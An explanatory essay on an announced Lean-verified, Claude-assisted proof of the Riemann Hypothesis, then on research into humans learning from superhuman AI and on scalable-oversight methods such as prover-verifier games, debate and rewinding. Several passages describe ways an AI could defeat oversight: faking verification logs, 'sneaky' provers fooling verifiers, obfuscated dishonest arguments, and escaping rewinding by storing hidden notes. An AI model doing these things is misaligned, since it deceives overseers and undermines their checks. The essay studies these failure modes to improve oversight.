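Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, began serious work on the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude on 6 October, and they had a proof by mid-November, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). On 20 November he posted a four-page statement and 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Only one file contained comments, as ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* points out.

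Alpöge adapted a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who had proved a counterpart of the hypothesis in an easier setting. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Stepanov used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced this technique with a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end. He also said that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his description of them "might make zero sense".

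Mathematicians who doubt a proof usually question its author, but this author could not have answered all their questions. They also had reason to be suspicious, because Anthropic had gone public the day before, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. Alpöge called the timing "horrible". If he had released only a long written argument, people might have taken years to decide whether to believe it.

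### How people checked it in a day

On 21 November the people who develop and use Lean and Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, certified the proof. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four checks: that the formal statement is right, that the code compiles, that the code proves the statement, and that the proof is valid.

The statement of the hypothesis was the easiest part for people to examine. Mathlib already contained a formal version, as *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reports, and experts had vetted it. In ordinary language, the statement is that if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. It excludes 1 because the zeta function is undefined there and Mathlib assigns it a default value.

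Volunteers put this statement in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. So neither he nor Claude could have proved an easier claim and called it the Riemann Hypothesis.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, kept a public record of the checks, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Sutherland reports that all 175,187 files had compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release. The main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland also converted the proof into a single file of about 62 gigabytes that contained no commands to run, so any malicious code in the original files could not interfere with the checking.

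A separately written kernel called nanoda accepted this file in 28 minutes. Another checker, con-leche, accepted it in just over three minutes. The Lean and Mathlib communities say con-leche comes with a formal proof that, assuming standard set theory, it cannot accept a false proof. That proof addresses the worry that all the kernels might share a flaw because they all follow Lean's rules.

Some runs failed at first. An older version of con-leche could not handle one definition in the proof and stopped without a verdict. Five files exceeded the step limit of a third checker, lean4lean, and passed once Sutherland raised the limit. He published these problems along with the results, the proof file and instructions for repeating the checks. Dozens of other people also compiled the code. ENTER.CO describes a rebuild on a computer with no network connection that produced a byte-for-byte identical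 file.

This repetition was important because Sutherland and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, who checked the proof separately, both used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The AI that had helped write the proof was also helping people test it. A deceptive system could in principle fake a log or quietly alter a checking program. This would be much harder if many people ran different checkers on their own machines, but only if some of them did so without the system's help, a precaution that would be essential with a superintelligence.

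The newsletter Understanding AI concluded that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs at once. That is nearly right, but a mistake in Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis would also matter. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* relays an early reaction from James Maynard, who said he was "98 or 99 percent certain" that the proof was correct. ENTER.CO quotes Daniel Litt as calling it "exceedingly likely to be correct".

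Alessandro Maria Masullo had also written a draft proof of the hypothesis, about 900 pages long and done without AI, which the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced hours after Alpöge's release. Understanding AI reports that mathematicians were still working through it. They could read Masullo's argument, unlike Alpöge's, but they didn't know whether it was right, whereas they knew that Alpöge's theorem was.

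The Clay Institute's website still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute will consider awarding the million-dollar prize only after a solution has been published in a qualifying outlet, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians generally accept it. No paper had been published by that date, so the institute could not consider a prize before late 2028. The rules require general acceptance but don't mention understanding, so it is unclear what would happen if mathematicians accepted the proof only because software had checked it.

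### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Many early reports described a written version of more than 250,000 pages. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that on 23 November Alpöge said this was a joke and acknowledged that much of the code was unnecessary, so the length of the release was a poor guide to how difficult the argument was.

Volunteers had already begun looking for parts they could remove. They found that the final argument took up only 6.6% of the code, according to ITHome, and that the rest built the tools it needed. Many of these tools were established mathematical theories that nobody had added to Mathlib. Automatically deleting unused code removed only about 8% of the lines, and the shortened version never compiled.

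On 25 November Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, released a much shorter proof he had developed with colleagues and Claude. It came in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines of code and a more readable one of about 300,000. Sernau replaced each definition with its full meaning, which turned the proof into one long, flat argument. He could then see repetition spread across separate files, remove it, and pack what was left into new definitions. Some parts needed new arguments.

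To see how much difference this made, suppose someone spends ten seconds on each line and works 40 hours a week, 52 weeks a year.

| Version | Lines | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.4 million | About 48,300 hours, or 23 working years |
| Readable edition | 300,000 | About 833 hours, or 21 weeks |
| Compact edition | 76,000 | About 211 hours, or just over 5 weeks |

Ten seconds is optimistic for a hard line of Lean. At a minute a line, the compact edition would take about 32 weeks, which a determined mathematician could still manage. The readable edition might well be quicker to understand despite being four times as long, since shorter code often leaves the reader more to work out.

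People could check Claude's rewritten proof in the same way as the old one, so they did not have to trust the rewriting. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that by 26 November six kernels had accepted the compact edition, and that it proved exactly the same theorems. But no mathematician had read it through. According to ITHome, Claude had written all of the new code and its documentation, while people gave directions and advice.

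### What people can follow so far

Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* says that Rubinstein has explained the basic argument in 15 steps. A central idea is to construct mathematical objects that are highly divisible but limited in size. A much older and simpler argument shows how this idea can limit the number of primes.

There are 184,756 ways to choose 10 things from 20. This number equals 20 × 19 × … × 11 divided by 10 × 9 × … × 1. The primes between 10 and 20 all appear in the first product, and nothing in the second can cancel them, so 184,756 is divisible by 11 × 13 × 17 × 19. For the same reason, the product of all the primes between 1,000 and 2,000 divides the number of ways to choose 1,000 things from 2,000. That number is less than 4¹⁰⁰⁰, which has 603 digits. Each of the primes is greater than 1,000, so the product of more than 200 of them would be more than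 4¹⁰⁰⁰. The range therefore contains at most 200 primes, and in fact it contains 135.

The new proof uses far more elaborate objects and gets a much tighter limit. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide to the Lean code, divides it into three stages:

1. The proof constructs certain weighted sums that measure how far the primes exceed their expected number. It shows that these sums stay below roughly the square root of x throughout long stretches of the number line. This uses chains of about √x "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For x = 1 million, a chain has about 1,000 links.
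2. If the zeta function had a zero with real part 0.7, say, it would add a wave to such a sum that grew like x⁰·⁷. At x = 10²⁰, that is 10,000 times the square root of x. A wave goes up as well as down, so it would eventually break through an upper limit. The proof uses a standard tool, the Mellin transform, to make sure that other waves cannot hide it.
3. Zeros away from the central line come in pairs, so that one with real part 0.3 implies another with real part 0.7. Ruling out every real part above 1/2 therefore rules out those below it as well.

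Mathematicians can follow the last two stages reasonably well. The first, which establishes the limit on the sums, is the difficult one. Rubinstein's draft guide, which he wrote with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It shows how the Riemann Hypothesis follows from the limit, but reduces the limit to thirteen further hypotheses and proves none of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation that builds on this work, but also leaves the crucial arithmetic bound unproved. Readers of either text can see why the limit implies the Riemann Hypothesis, but they have to trust Lean that the limit holds.

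Root.cz described two longer reconstructions meant to fill this gap, one of 1,687 pages from a project called rh-lean-roadmap and one of 1,155 pages by the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki. AI did much of the writing in both, and nobody had completed an independent human review of either. They may be accurate, but Lean cannot check them as it checked Sernau's version, and they could differ from the code as the Navier–Stokes paper did.

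### Is the proof beyond human comprehension?

The proof seems to have been too long to read and badly explained, but nothing so far suggests that it uses concepts a human mind cannot form. Its subjects include elliptic curves and theta functions, which mathematicians have studied since the nineteenth century, and much of the code only supplies theories that specialists already knew but Mathlib lacked. Few people have mastered all of these subjects, and Alpöge said he had not, but mathematicians can fill the gaps in their knowledge by studying or working together.

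The number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł says he recently reduced a 49-page proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis to half a page. This hypothesis is weaker than the Riemann Hypothesis and says that the real parts of the zeros all stay below some fixed number less than 1. Sernau's team shortened the Riemann code by a larger factor, about 230, but the remaining 76,000 lines are still far more than anyone can keep in mind. Half a page is short enough for an expert to learn and explain to a colleague. Nobody yet knows whether the first stage of the Riemann proof can be made that short. If it can't, people may be able to understand each part of the argument but never the whole.

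Mathematicians have good reasons to keep trying. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, quoted in Understanding AI, said in March that they prize problems like this partly because a solution should require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile hopes a proof would complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics, "something like a Rosetta Stone". IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he was talking about a proof that is both correct and understood.

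Other benefits need only a correct proof. Mathematicians had proved many theorems by assuming the Riemann Hypothesis or a generalised version of it. Alpöge's code also proves the generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. Any theorem that relied only on these assumptions is now fully proved, even if nobody understands why the assumptions are true.

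The rapid progress since November is harder to interpret as a sign of human understanding, because AI did so much of the simplifying and explaining. On 29 November, Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to further relatives of the zeta function. Its code compiles but relies on three extra assumptions, and Root.cz notes that people still have to check whether these match the published theorems they are meant to represent. Extending an idea is normally a sign of understanding it, but an AI system can also adapt Lean code that no person has understood. It would be better evidence if a mathematician could explain, without an AI's help, why the limit in the first stage holds.

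## Can people learn what a superhuman system has discovered?

One way to find out whether people have learned from an AI system is to test them before and after it teaches them. This is easiest in games, where programs have outplayed people for years and researchers can measure how well someone plays. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted ideas from AlphaZero and tried to teach them to four of the world's best chess players. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games.

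### Finding ideas inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who will win from a given position, with a search that uses the network to explore how the game might continue. Each layer of the network turns the position into a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a set of weights on these numbers. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly a position shows the concept.

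To find the weights, the researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines that its search had rejected. They looked for weights that scored each position on the chosen line higher than its counterpart on a rejected line, while keeping the total size of the weights as small as possible. Suppose a layer had only three numbers. On the chosen line, they were (2, 5, 1) in the first position and (3, 6, 1) in the second. On a rejected line, they were (2, 3, 4) and then (3, 4, 2). Putting all the weight on the second number would work, because 5 is more than 3 and 6 is more than 4. The researchers wouldn't need to know what that number meant. The real layers they searched had 16,384 numbers each.

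Many of the resulting concepts were useless or already familiar. To find advanced ones, the researchers focused on positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They then tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions showing the concept. They trained the earlier version on some of those positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

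The last filter was for novelty. The researchers tried to reconstruct each concept from patterns in grandmasters' games and from patterns in AlphaZero's games, and kept it only if the reconstruction from AlphaZero's games was consistently better. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so roughly 17 in every 1,000 passed both filters.

### Teaching the grandmasters

Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, usually with four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

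| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved. They did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper's counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3 for this average, not the 0.12 it reports, so the gain is less than three standard errors above zero rather than about seven. The gain is probably not just luck, but the evidence is much weaker than the published figure suggests.

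It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lessons may only have encouraged them to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves. The experiment with the earlier version of AlphaZero could test for this because it included training on random positions, but the experiment with people had no such comparison. A larger study could show some grandmasters AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions and see whether they improved as much as the others.

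In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn. It then moved the bishop back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. On this concept, the grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two.

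Schut and colleagues concede that it may not be clear what this puzzle has in common with others for the same concept. They describe the concept, roughly, as exploiting an opponent's weaknesses to improve the placement of pieces, but warn that this may miss some of the idea. If the grandmaster did learn the concept, they could use it without anyone being able to say exactly what it was. This would be only partial understanding, because understanding an idea also includes being able to explain it.

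### How Go players changed after 2016

The board game Go provides evidence from far more people. In March 2016 AlphaGo, another DeepMind program, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol. In the second game it played the now famous move 37. AlphaGo calculated that a person had a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing that move. Comparable programs became publicly available the next year, and professionals began to study with them.

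In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues analysed 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game. They used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to compare each move with the best one it could find. If KataGo's move would win 55% of the time and the player's move 52%, the player's move scored 97 out of 100.

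The quality of play changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. Players also began to leave known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before 2016, the moves that left known sequences were about 0.6 points worse than other moves, after allowing for differences between players and stages of the game. Afterwards, these novel moves improved by 1.1 points and other moves by 0.6, which narrowed the gap to about 0.1 points.

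The timing suggests that the programs caused the improvement, but other things could have changed in the same years. *Computers and chess masters* describes a comparison between Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the programs, and their peers who did. Only the peers improved significantly. Military service might have held the soldiers back in other ways, but the comparison is better evidence than the timing alone.

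Players could have improved just by memorising the programs' moves. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* points out that people's moves have matched those of such a program much more often since 2017, and suggests that people are copying its solutions. Shin and colleagues agree that some of this may be happening, but give several reasons to think it isn't the whole explanation:

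- About 60% of the players' moves differed from KataGo's first choice, and these moves improved too.
- By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before, but players also improved between moves 21 and 50.
- Players improved at responding when their opponent departed from KataGo's recommended moves, which a memorised sequence would not have prepared them for.

These results show that players can apply what they learned in new positions, but not that they know why it works. A player could pick up a habit from a program, such as invading a corner early, and use it successfully in positions the program never showed them. To test for understanding, researchers would have to ask players when the habit fails and why.

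The players also learned only a small part of what the programs can do. *Computers and chess masters* reports an analysis by Choi and colleagues in which the improvement levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human has had an Elo rating, a standard measure of playing strength, above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor, reached 5,185. Under the usual formula, a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it. Some of this difference may be a capacity gap, because the programs can examine far more continuations than a person.

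### Training a system to be easier to check

The chess and Go players had to work out the ideas from examples of good play. Another approach is to train a system to write out its reasoning so that people can follow it. Researchers use the term "legibility" for how easily a given reader can follow and check an output.

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) begins by showing that training can make a language model's solutions harder to understand. The researchers trained a model to solve school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. It began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible, though the answers were still right. The researchers gave people 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was valid. According to OpenAI, where the team worked, people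 made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on ones from a less heavily trained model.

The researchers then trained the model through a repeated game:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. A much larger model, the prover, receives a problem and an instruction to be either "helpful" or "sneaky".
3. The helpful prover earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover for incorrect ones that do.
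4. Both kinds of solution go into the training material for the next verifier, and the game starts again.

In the version that worked best, the reward depended on how convincing the verifier rated a solution compared with others for the same problem. If a wrong solution scores 0.8 above the average, the sneaky prover gains 0.8 and the helpful prover loses 0.8. Either prover gets −1 for a solution that scores below the average, so neither can do well without being convincing.

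Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier. People weren't part of the training, but they became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as those of the original model, and more of them were correct. The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler, and in a pilot study with design flaws, people seemed to get worse at spotting them.

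The helpful prover still solved fewer problems than the model rewarded only for correct answers. Researchers call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. In 2026, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* proposed avoiding it by using two models. Developers would first train a solver only for accuracy, then train a "translator" to turn its solutions into a form that a weaker system can check.

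It is uncertain whether either method would work for a superintelligence. Kirchner and colleagues needed problems with known answers to train the models, and tested only school mathematics. Their method worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to read. The researchers say poorly chosen settings might explain this, but they also suspect that some verifiers are too weak. If so, the method could fail when the prover is furthest ahead of its checkers, which is when people would most need it.

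### New words and better teachers

People may also lack words for what a system has discovered. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people and AI systems have different concepts and should develop new words for them. These words would express either human concepts that people want to teach machines or machine concepts that people need to learn. A good word would be general enough to reuse but specific enough to be informative.

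Researchers have created one new word that controls the length of a language model's answers and another that makes the answers more varied. This shows that a new word can help people give a model instructions. But people already understood length and variety, so it doesn't show that a word can teach them an unfamiliar concept. To test that, researchers could invent a word for one of AlphaZero's concepts, teach it to some grandmasters through examples, and give others the same examples without the word. If the word helps, the first group should be better at recognising the concept in new positions.

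*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that a language model should actively help people understand it through conversation. The model would track what the user knows and use this to improve their understanding of the model. For example, if a user has said they don't know what gravitational waves are, the model should take this into account when explaining something that depends on them. It could also keep an organised record of what the user understands and what confuses them.

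A good human tutor adapts explanations to what the student believes, but the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves had no such help. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero to find out why their ideas fail. But a model with information about a user's beliefs could also give the explanation the user is most likely to accept, whether or not it is accurate. Researchers would therefore need to measure what users can do after the conversation, as well as how well they think they understand.

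### When a satisfying explanation is false

An explanation in familiar terms might not describe what the system does. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) looked for human chess concepts, such as control of the centre, inside a network that plays at grandmaster level. The researchers could detect these concepts with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper layers. An explanation based on control of the centre might therefore describe the early stages of the calculation well but miss much of what happens later. But the deeper layers might still contain these concepts in a form the researchers' method couldn't detect.

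Kirchner and colleagues say that legibility lets a reader check whether a solution is correct, regardless of how the model reached it. So a legible solution doesn't have to describe the system's own reasoning either. That is enough for someone who wants to know whether a theorem is true and why. Claude's shorter version of the Riemann proof, for example, is just as valid if the original was found in a different way. But someone who wants to predict how a system will behave in a new situation needs an explanation of what the system itself does, and a valid argument for its last answer may not help.

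One test is whether the learner can predict what the system will do in new cases. The grandmasters took a test like this, but every puzzle was based on one of the concepts they were learning, so they never had to recognise a position where the concept didn't apply. A harder test would mix in ordinary positions where AlphaZero plays the obvious move. Someone who had learned only to look for surprising moves would get these wrong.

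The test should also include cases where the explanation and a plausible rival lead to different predictions. Suppose people are told that AlphaZero gave up its queen because the advanced pawn had exposed Black's king. They could move that pawn back and run AlphaZero again. Schut and colleagues say White would be losing without the pawn's advance, so AlphaZero should no longer give up the queen. If it still did, the explanation would be wrong or incomplete.

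Researchers can also change the network instead of the position. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, the study's earlier version, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) strengthened concepts inside AlphaZero to see whether its moves changed. They did this only for concepts that people had already labelled, so the test doesn't confirm their explanations of the new concepts.

Another test is whether people can apply an idea to a problem that the teacher didn't choose. The Go players did this when opponents played unexpected moves. A mathematician could try to use a technique learned from an AI system to prove a related theorem without the system's help. Repeated success would be hard to explain if the mathematician had only memorised the original proof. Failure wouldn't show that the explanation was false, because the new problem might be too hard.

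A learner who understands an idea should also be able to correct mistakes in an explanation of it. Researchers could give people some sound explanations and some with a subtle error, then ask them to find and fix each error. The sneaky prover could supply the faulty explanations. People who accepted sound and faulty explanations equally often would not have understood them, even if they found them clear.

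To find out whether the explanation helped, researchers would need to compare several groups. One could receive the explanation with examples, another the examples alone, and a third the examples with a plausible but false explanation. If all three did equally well on later tests, people would have learned from the examples rather than the explanation. If the third group felt as confident as the first but did worse, that would be direct evidence that people cannot rely on their sense that they have understood.

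Even a learner who passed all these tests might have learned something false. The grandmasters' answers counted as correct when they matched AlphaZero's. That is reasonable because AlphaZero has proved its strength by winning games. A superintelligence giving advice on tax policy would have no comparable record at first. People might learn to predict its recommendations perfectly and explain the reasoning behind them, but they would still need separate evidence that the policies work.

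## Can a person judge a debate between systems that know more?

If a superintelligence recommended a tax policy, people could look for evidence from a second AI system that gained by exposing the first one's mistakes. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems this way. Two systems answer a question and take turns making short statements. A person who may know far less than either system then decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Because one system's win is the other's loss, each has a reason to look for flaws in the other's statements. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

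### Following a disagreement to a single fact

In an example from the paper, one system recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge prefers it. The first system points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge's opinion may change with every statement, so the debate should continue until one side can say nothing more to change it. The judge never hears everything about the two places, but doesn't need to if both systems always make their strongest reply, because the chain of objections the judge hears is then the one that decides the question.

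The same idea works for long calculations. Suppose two systems have added up 1,024 payments in a company's accounts. System A says the total is $70,100, and system B says this is wrong. The judge can look up any payment but has no time to add them all.

1. A gives totals for the first 512 payments ($35,100) and the last 512 ($35,000). The judge checks that these add up to $70,100.
2. B says which of the two totals is wrong, and chooses the first.
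3. A splits those 512 payments into two groups of 256 and gives a total for each. The judge checks the addition again.
4. After ten rounds of halving, only one payment is left. A has committed itself to the claim that payment 389 was $160. The judge looks it up, finds that it was $60, and rules for B.

The judge has done ten additions and looked up one number, instead of doing 1,023 additions. A list of about a million payments would need only twenty rounds. If A's total is wrong, at least one of its two subtotals must also be wrong, so B can follow the error down to a single payment. If A's total is right, A can give correct subtotals every time, so B cannot win.

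Debate depends on B knowing where to look, because a judge who chose halves at random would reach a single wrong payment only once in 1,024 attempts. The sum-check protocol avoids this problem by turning the claim into a formula in which a lie would cause errors almost everywhere.

### What "optimal play" assumes

Irving and colleagues proved that an efficient judge can decide any question in PSPACE if both debaters play optimally. PSPACE is the class of problems that can be solved with limited memory, and Shamir showed that a checker can verify answers to them with a single prover. The debaters play a game that represents the question and ends in a position that is easy to judge, and the one with the right answer can force a win. Shamir's method requires turning the claim into a formula, but the debate result still holds when the judge relies on a source whose workings nobody can inspect,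 such as human judgement.

Optimal play is a very strong assumption. If two perfect chess players played from a given position, one game would show what result each side could force. A game between two grandmasters wouldn't, because the loser may have missed a good move. Solving the hardest problems in PSPACE might take longer than the age of the universe, and a debater who couldn't solve them might not know which statement to challenge. Irving and colleagues described their theorem as an analogy and didn't expect practical systems to reach all of PSPACE.

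Training might also fail to produce good debaters. Irving and colleagues worried that two systems could both learn to be honest and then forget how to catch lies, because neither was telling any. One could then start lying again and win for a while.

A debate can also fail to expose a dishonest prediction when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a system predicts the effects of a tax reform month by month, and each month has an even chance of going well. A dishonest system could describe twenty good months in a row, which has about a one-in-a-million chance of happening. If the debate narrows the dispute by repeatedly halving the period, the judge ends up looking at one good month, which is not suspicious. Irving and colleagues did not know of a natural way to fix this.

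### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a more general problem in debates between people. They found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. They called this an obfuscated argument.

For example, in 1880 mathematicians had Lucas's proof that 2⁶⁷ − 1 was composite, but nobody knew its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater had claimed it was prime, on the grounds that it had no factor up to six billion and none between six billion and its square root, about 12 billion. One of these claims had to be false, but an honest opponent could only guess which. If the debater had kept halving the range and the opponent had kept guessing which half contained a factor, then after about 34 rounds the judge would almost certainly have been looking at a number that wasn't a factor, and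 would have ruled for the liar.

Barnes and Christiano use a similar example with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, but they don't think it would cause trouble in practice. An honest debater could explain that factoring is hard, so the failure to find a factor means little. They were more concerned about the physics questions in their experiments, where dishonest arguments looked much like honest ones. A debater could make such an argument as follows:

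1. Choose a claim that would support the wrong answer, sounds reasonable, and has about an even chance of being true.
2. Argue that the claim is true and that the answer follows from it.
3. Defend that claim in the same way, and keep going.

A debater eventually either has a true claim to defend or has collected enough plausible falsehoods to support almost any claim. The opponent can say that there is probably a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument. Every step the judge checks in a sound argument is correct, and so is almost every step in an obfuscated one.

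Long arguments can easily fail even when everyone is honest. If an argument has 100 steps and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 37%. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a long argument only if they could find a flaw by checking steps at random. The argument must therefore be short enough for a random check to find a single flaw, or its conclusion must hold unless a large number of steps are flawed.

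Debate is designed for knowledge that a system works out step by step, rather than knowledge it learns from large amounts of data. A radiologist who has seen 50,000 scans may be right to worry about a shadow without being able to give an argument that a layperson could check. If a superintelligence knows things in this way, it might win few debates about them even when it is right.

### Prover-estimator debate

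One response to obfuscated arguments is to let the doubter express uncertainty. An earlier proposal, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), avoided such arguments by making the debaters write out every step in a form people could judge. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues try to avoid them while still examining only a small part of the argument. The prover divides a claim into smaller ones, and the estimator, who is the doubter, estimates how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks one of these claims and says whether its estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process with that claim until they reach something a person can judge.

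In the 1880 debate, the prover might divide the possible factors into ten ranges and claim that none of them contained a factor. The estimator could reply that each range was 90% likely to contain no factor, but that one of them definitely did contain one. The dishonest prover, instead of the honest estimator, now has to locate the flaw. To earn a large reward, it would have to point to a badly wrong estimate, which it couldn't do without knowing roughly where the factor was.

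The estimator needs only somewhat more computing power than the prover, as long as the prover divides each claim into only a few parts. In the mathematical guarantee, each additional part multiplies the limit on the estimator's work by about eight.

An honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define this with a number ρ. If each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ × ε. Suppose that two-thirds of the studies of a drug are favourable, and the claim is that most are. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. But if an argument has 1,000 steps that all have to be right, ρ is 1,000. Even a one in 1,000 chance of error at each step could then make the conclusion certain to be wrong.

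This rule is cautious. When an argument is unstable, an honest prover may lose even if the argument is true, but an honest estimator can still defeat it on average if it is false. That caution seems sensible for claims that combine many uncertain judgements. It is less helpful for long mathematical proofs, where every step usually matters, though a proof assistant can check those proofs.

The guarantee also weakens as debates get longer. If ρ is 4 and the prover divides the claim five times, the honest prover's guaranteed average reward is only 1/4,096, out of a maximum of 1. Developers might struggle to detect such a small advantage in training. The theory was also hard to get right. The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three researchers who later joined the paper found and corrected the mistake.

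### Doing without an honest opponent

Debate needs at least one system to argue for the right answer, but two copies of a superintelligence might share a false belief, or both might prefer to hide the truth. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) therefore returns to questioning a single prover, this time about calculations that repeatedly consult an oracle, an opaque source such as human judgement.

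No efficient method can check all such calculations, because the result might depend on every one of the oracle's answers. Chen and colleagues show that a checker can do much better when the result is robust, meaning it would stay the same if a small fraction of the answers changed.

Suppose an AI system reads 10,000 complaints about a company and reports that most are justified. If changing any 1% of its assessments would leave that conclusion the same, the conclusion can be false only if more than 100 assessments are wrong. People who checked 300 complaints at random would then have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the errors. The claim that no complaint is justified isn't robust in this way, because a single justified complaint would make it false.

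The system must settle on all 10,000 assessments before it learns which ones people will check. Otherwise it could answer those 300 correctly and make up the rest. Chen and colleagues solve this by having the prover send a short mathematical summary of its answers in advance. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) instead relies on people being able to save an AI model's state and restore it later. The checker asks about one complaint, rewinds the model to just before the question, and asks about another. The model can't adjust its second answer to fit the first, because it has no memory of the first. Rewinding therefore works much like questioning several provers that cannot communicate.

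Guan and colleagues tested the method on calculations that consulted an image classifier in place of human judgement. The largest calculation needed about 67 million answers from the classifier, but the checker typically needed only about 76. Checking was faster than repeating the calculation only when the calculation needed more than about seven million answers. Human judgements cost far more than a classifier's, so the method could be worthwhile for much smaller calculations that rely on them.

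Rewinding fails if the model can leave itself a note somewhere that the checker doesn't rewind. People would therefore have to control every place where a superintelligence could store information. That might be possible on an isolated computer, but not if the system had internet access.

### Learning from the judge's verdicts

Most of this theory is about who would win a debate if both sides already knew how to play. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) ask whether systems could learn the right answers from a judge's verdicts. This is harder than learning from ordinary examples, because the systems find out only whether a debate convinced the judge, not what the correct answer is.

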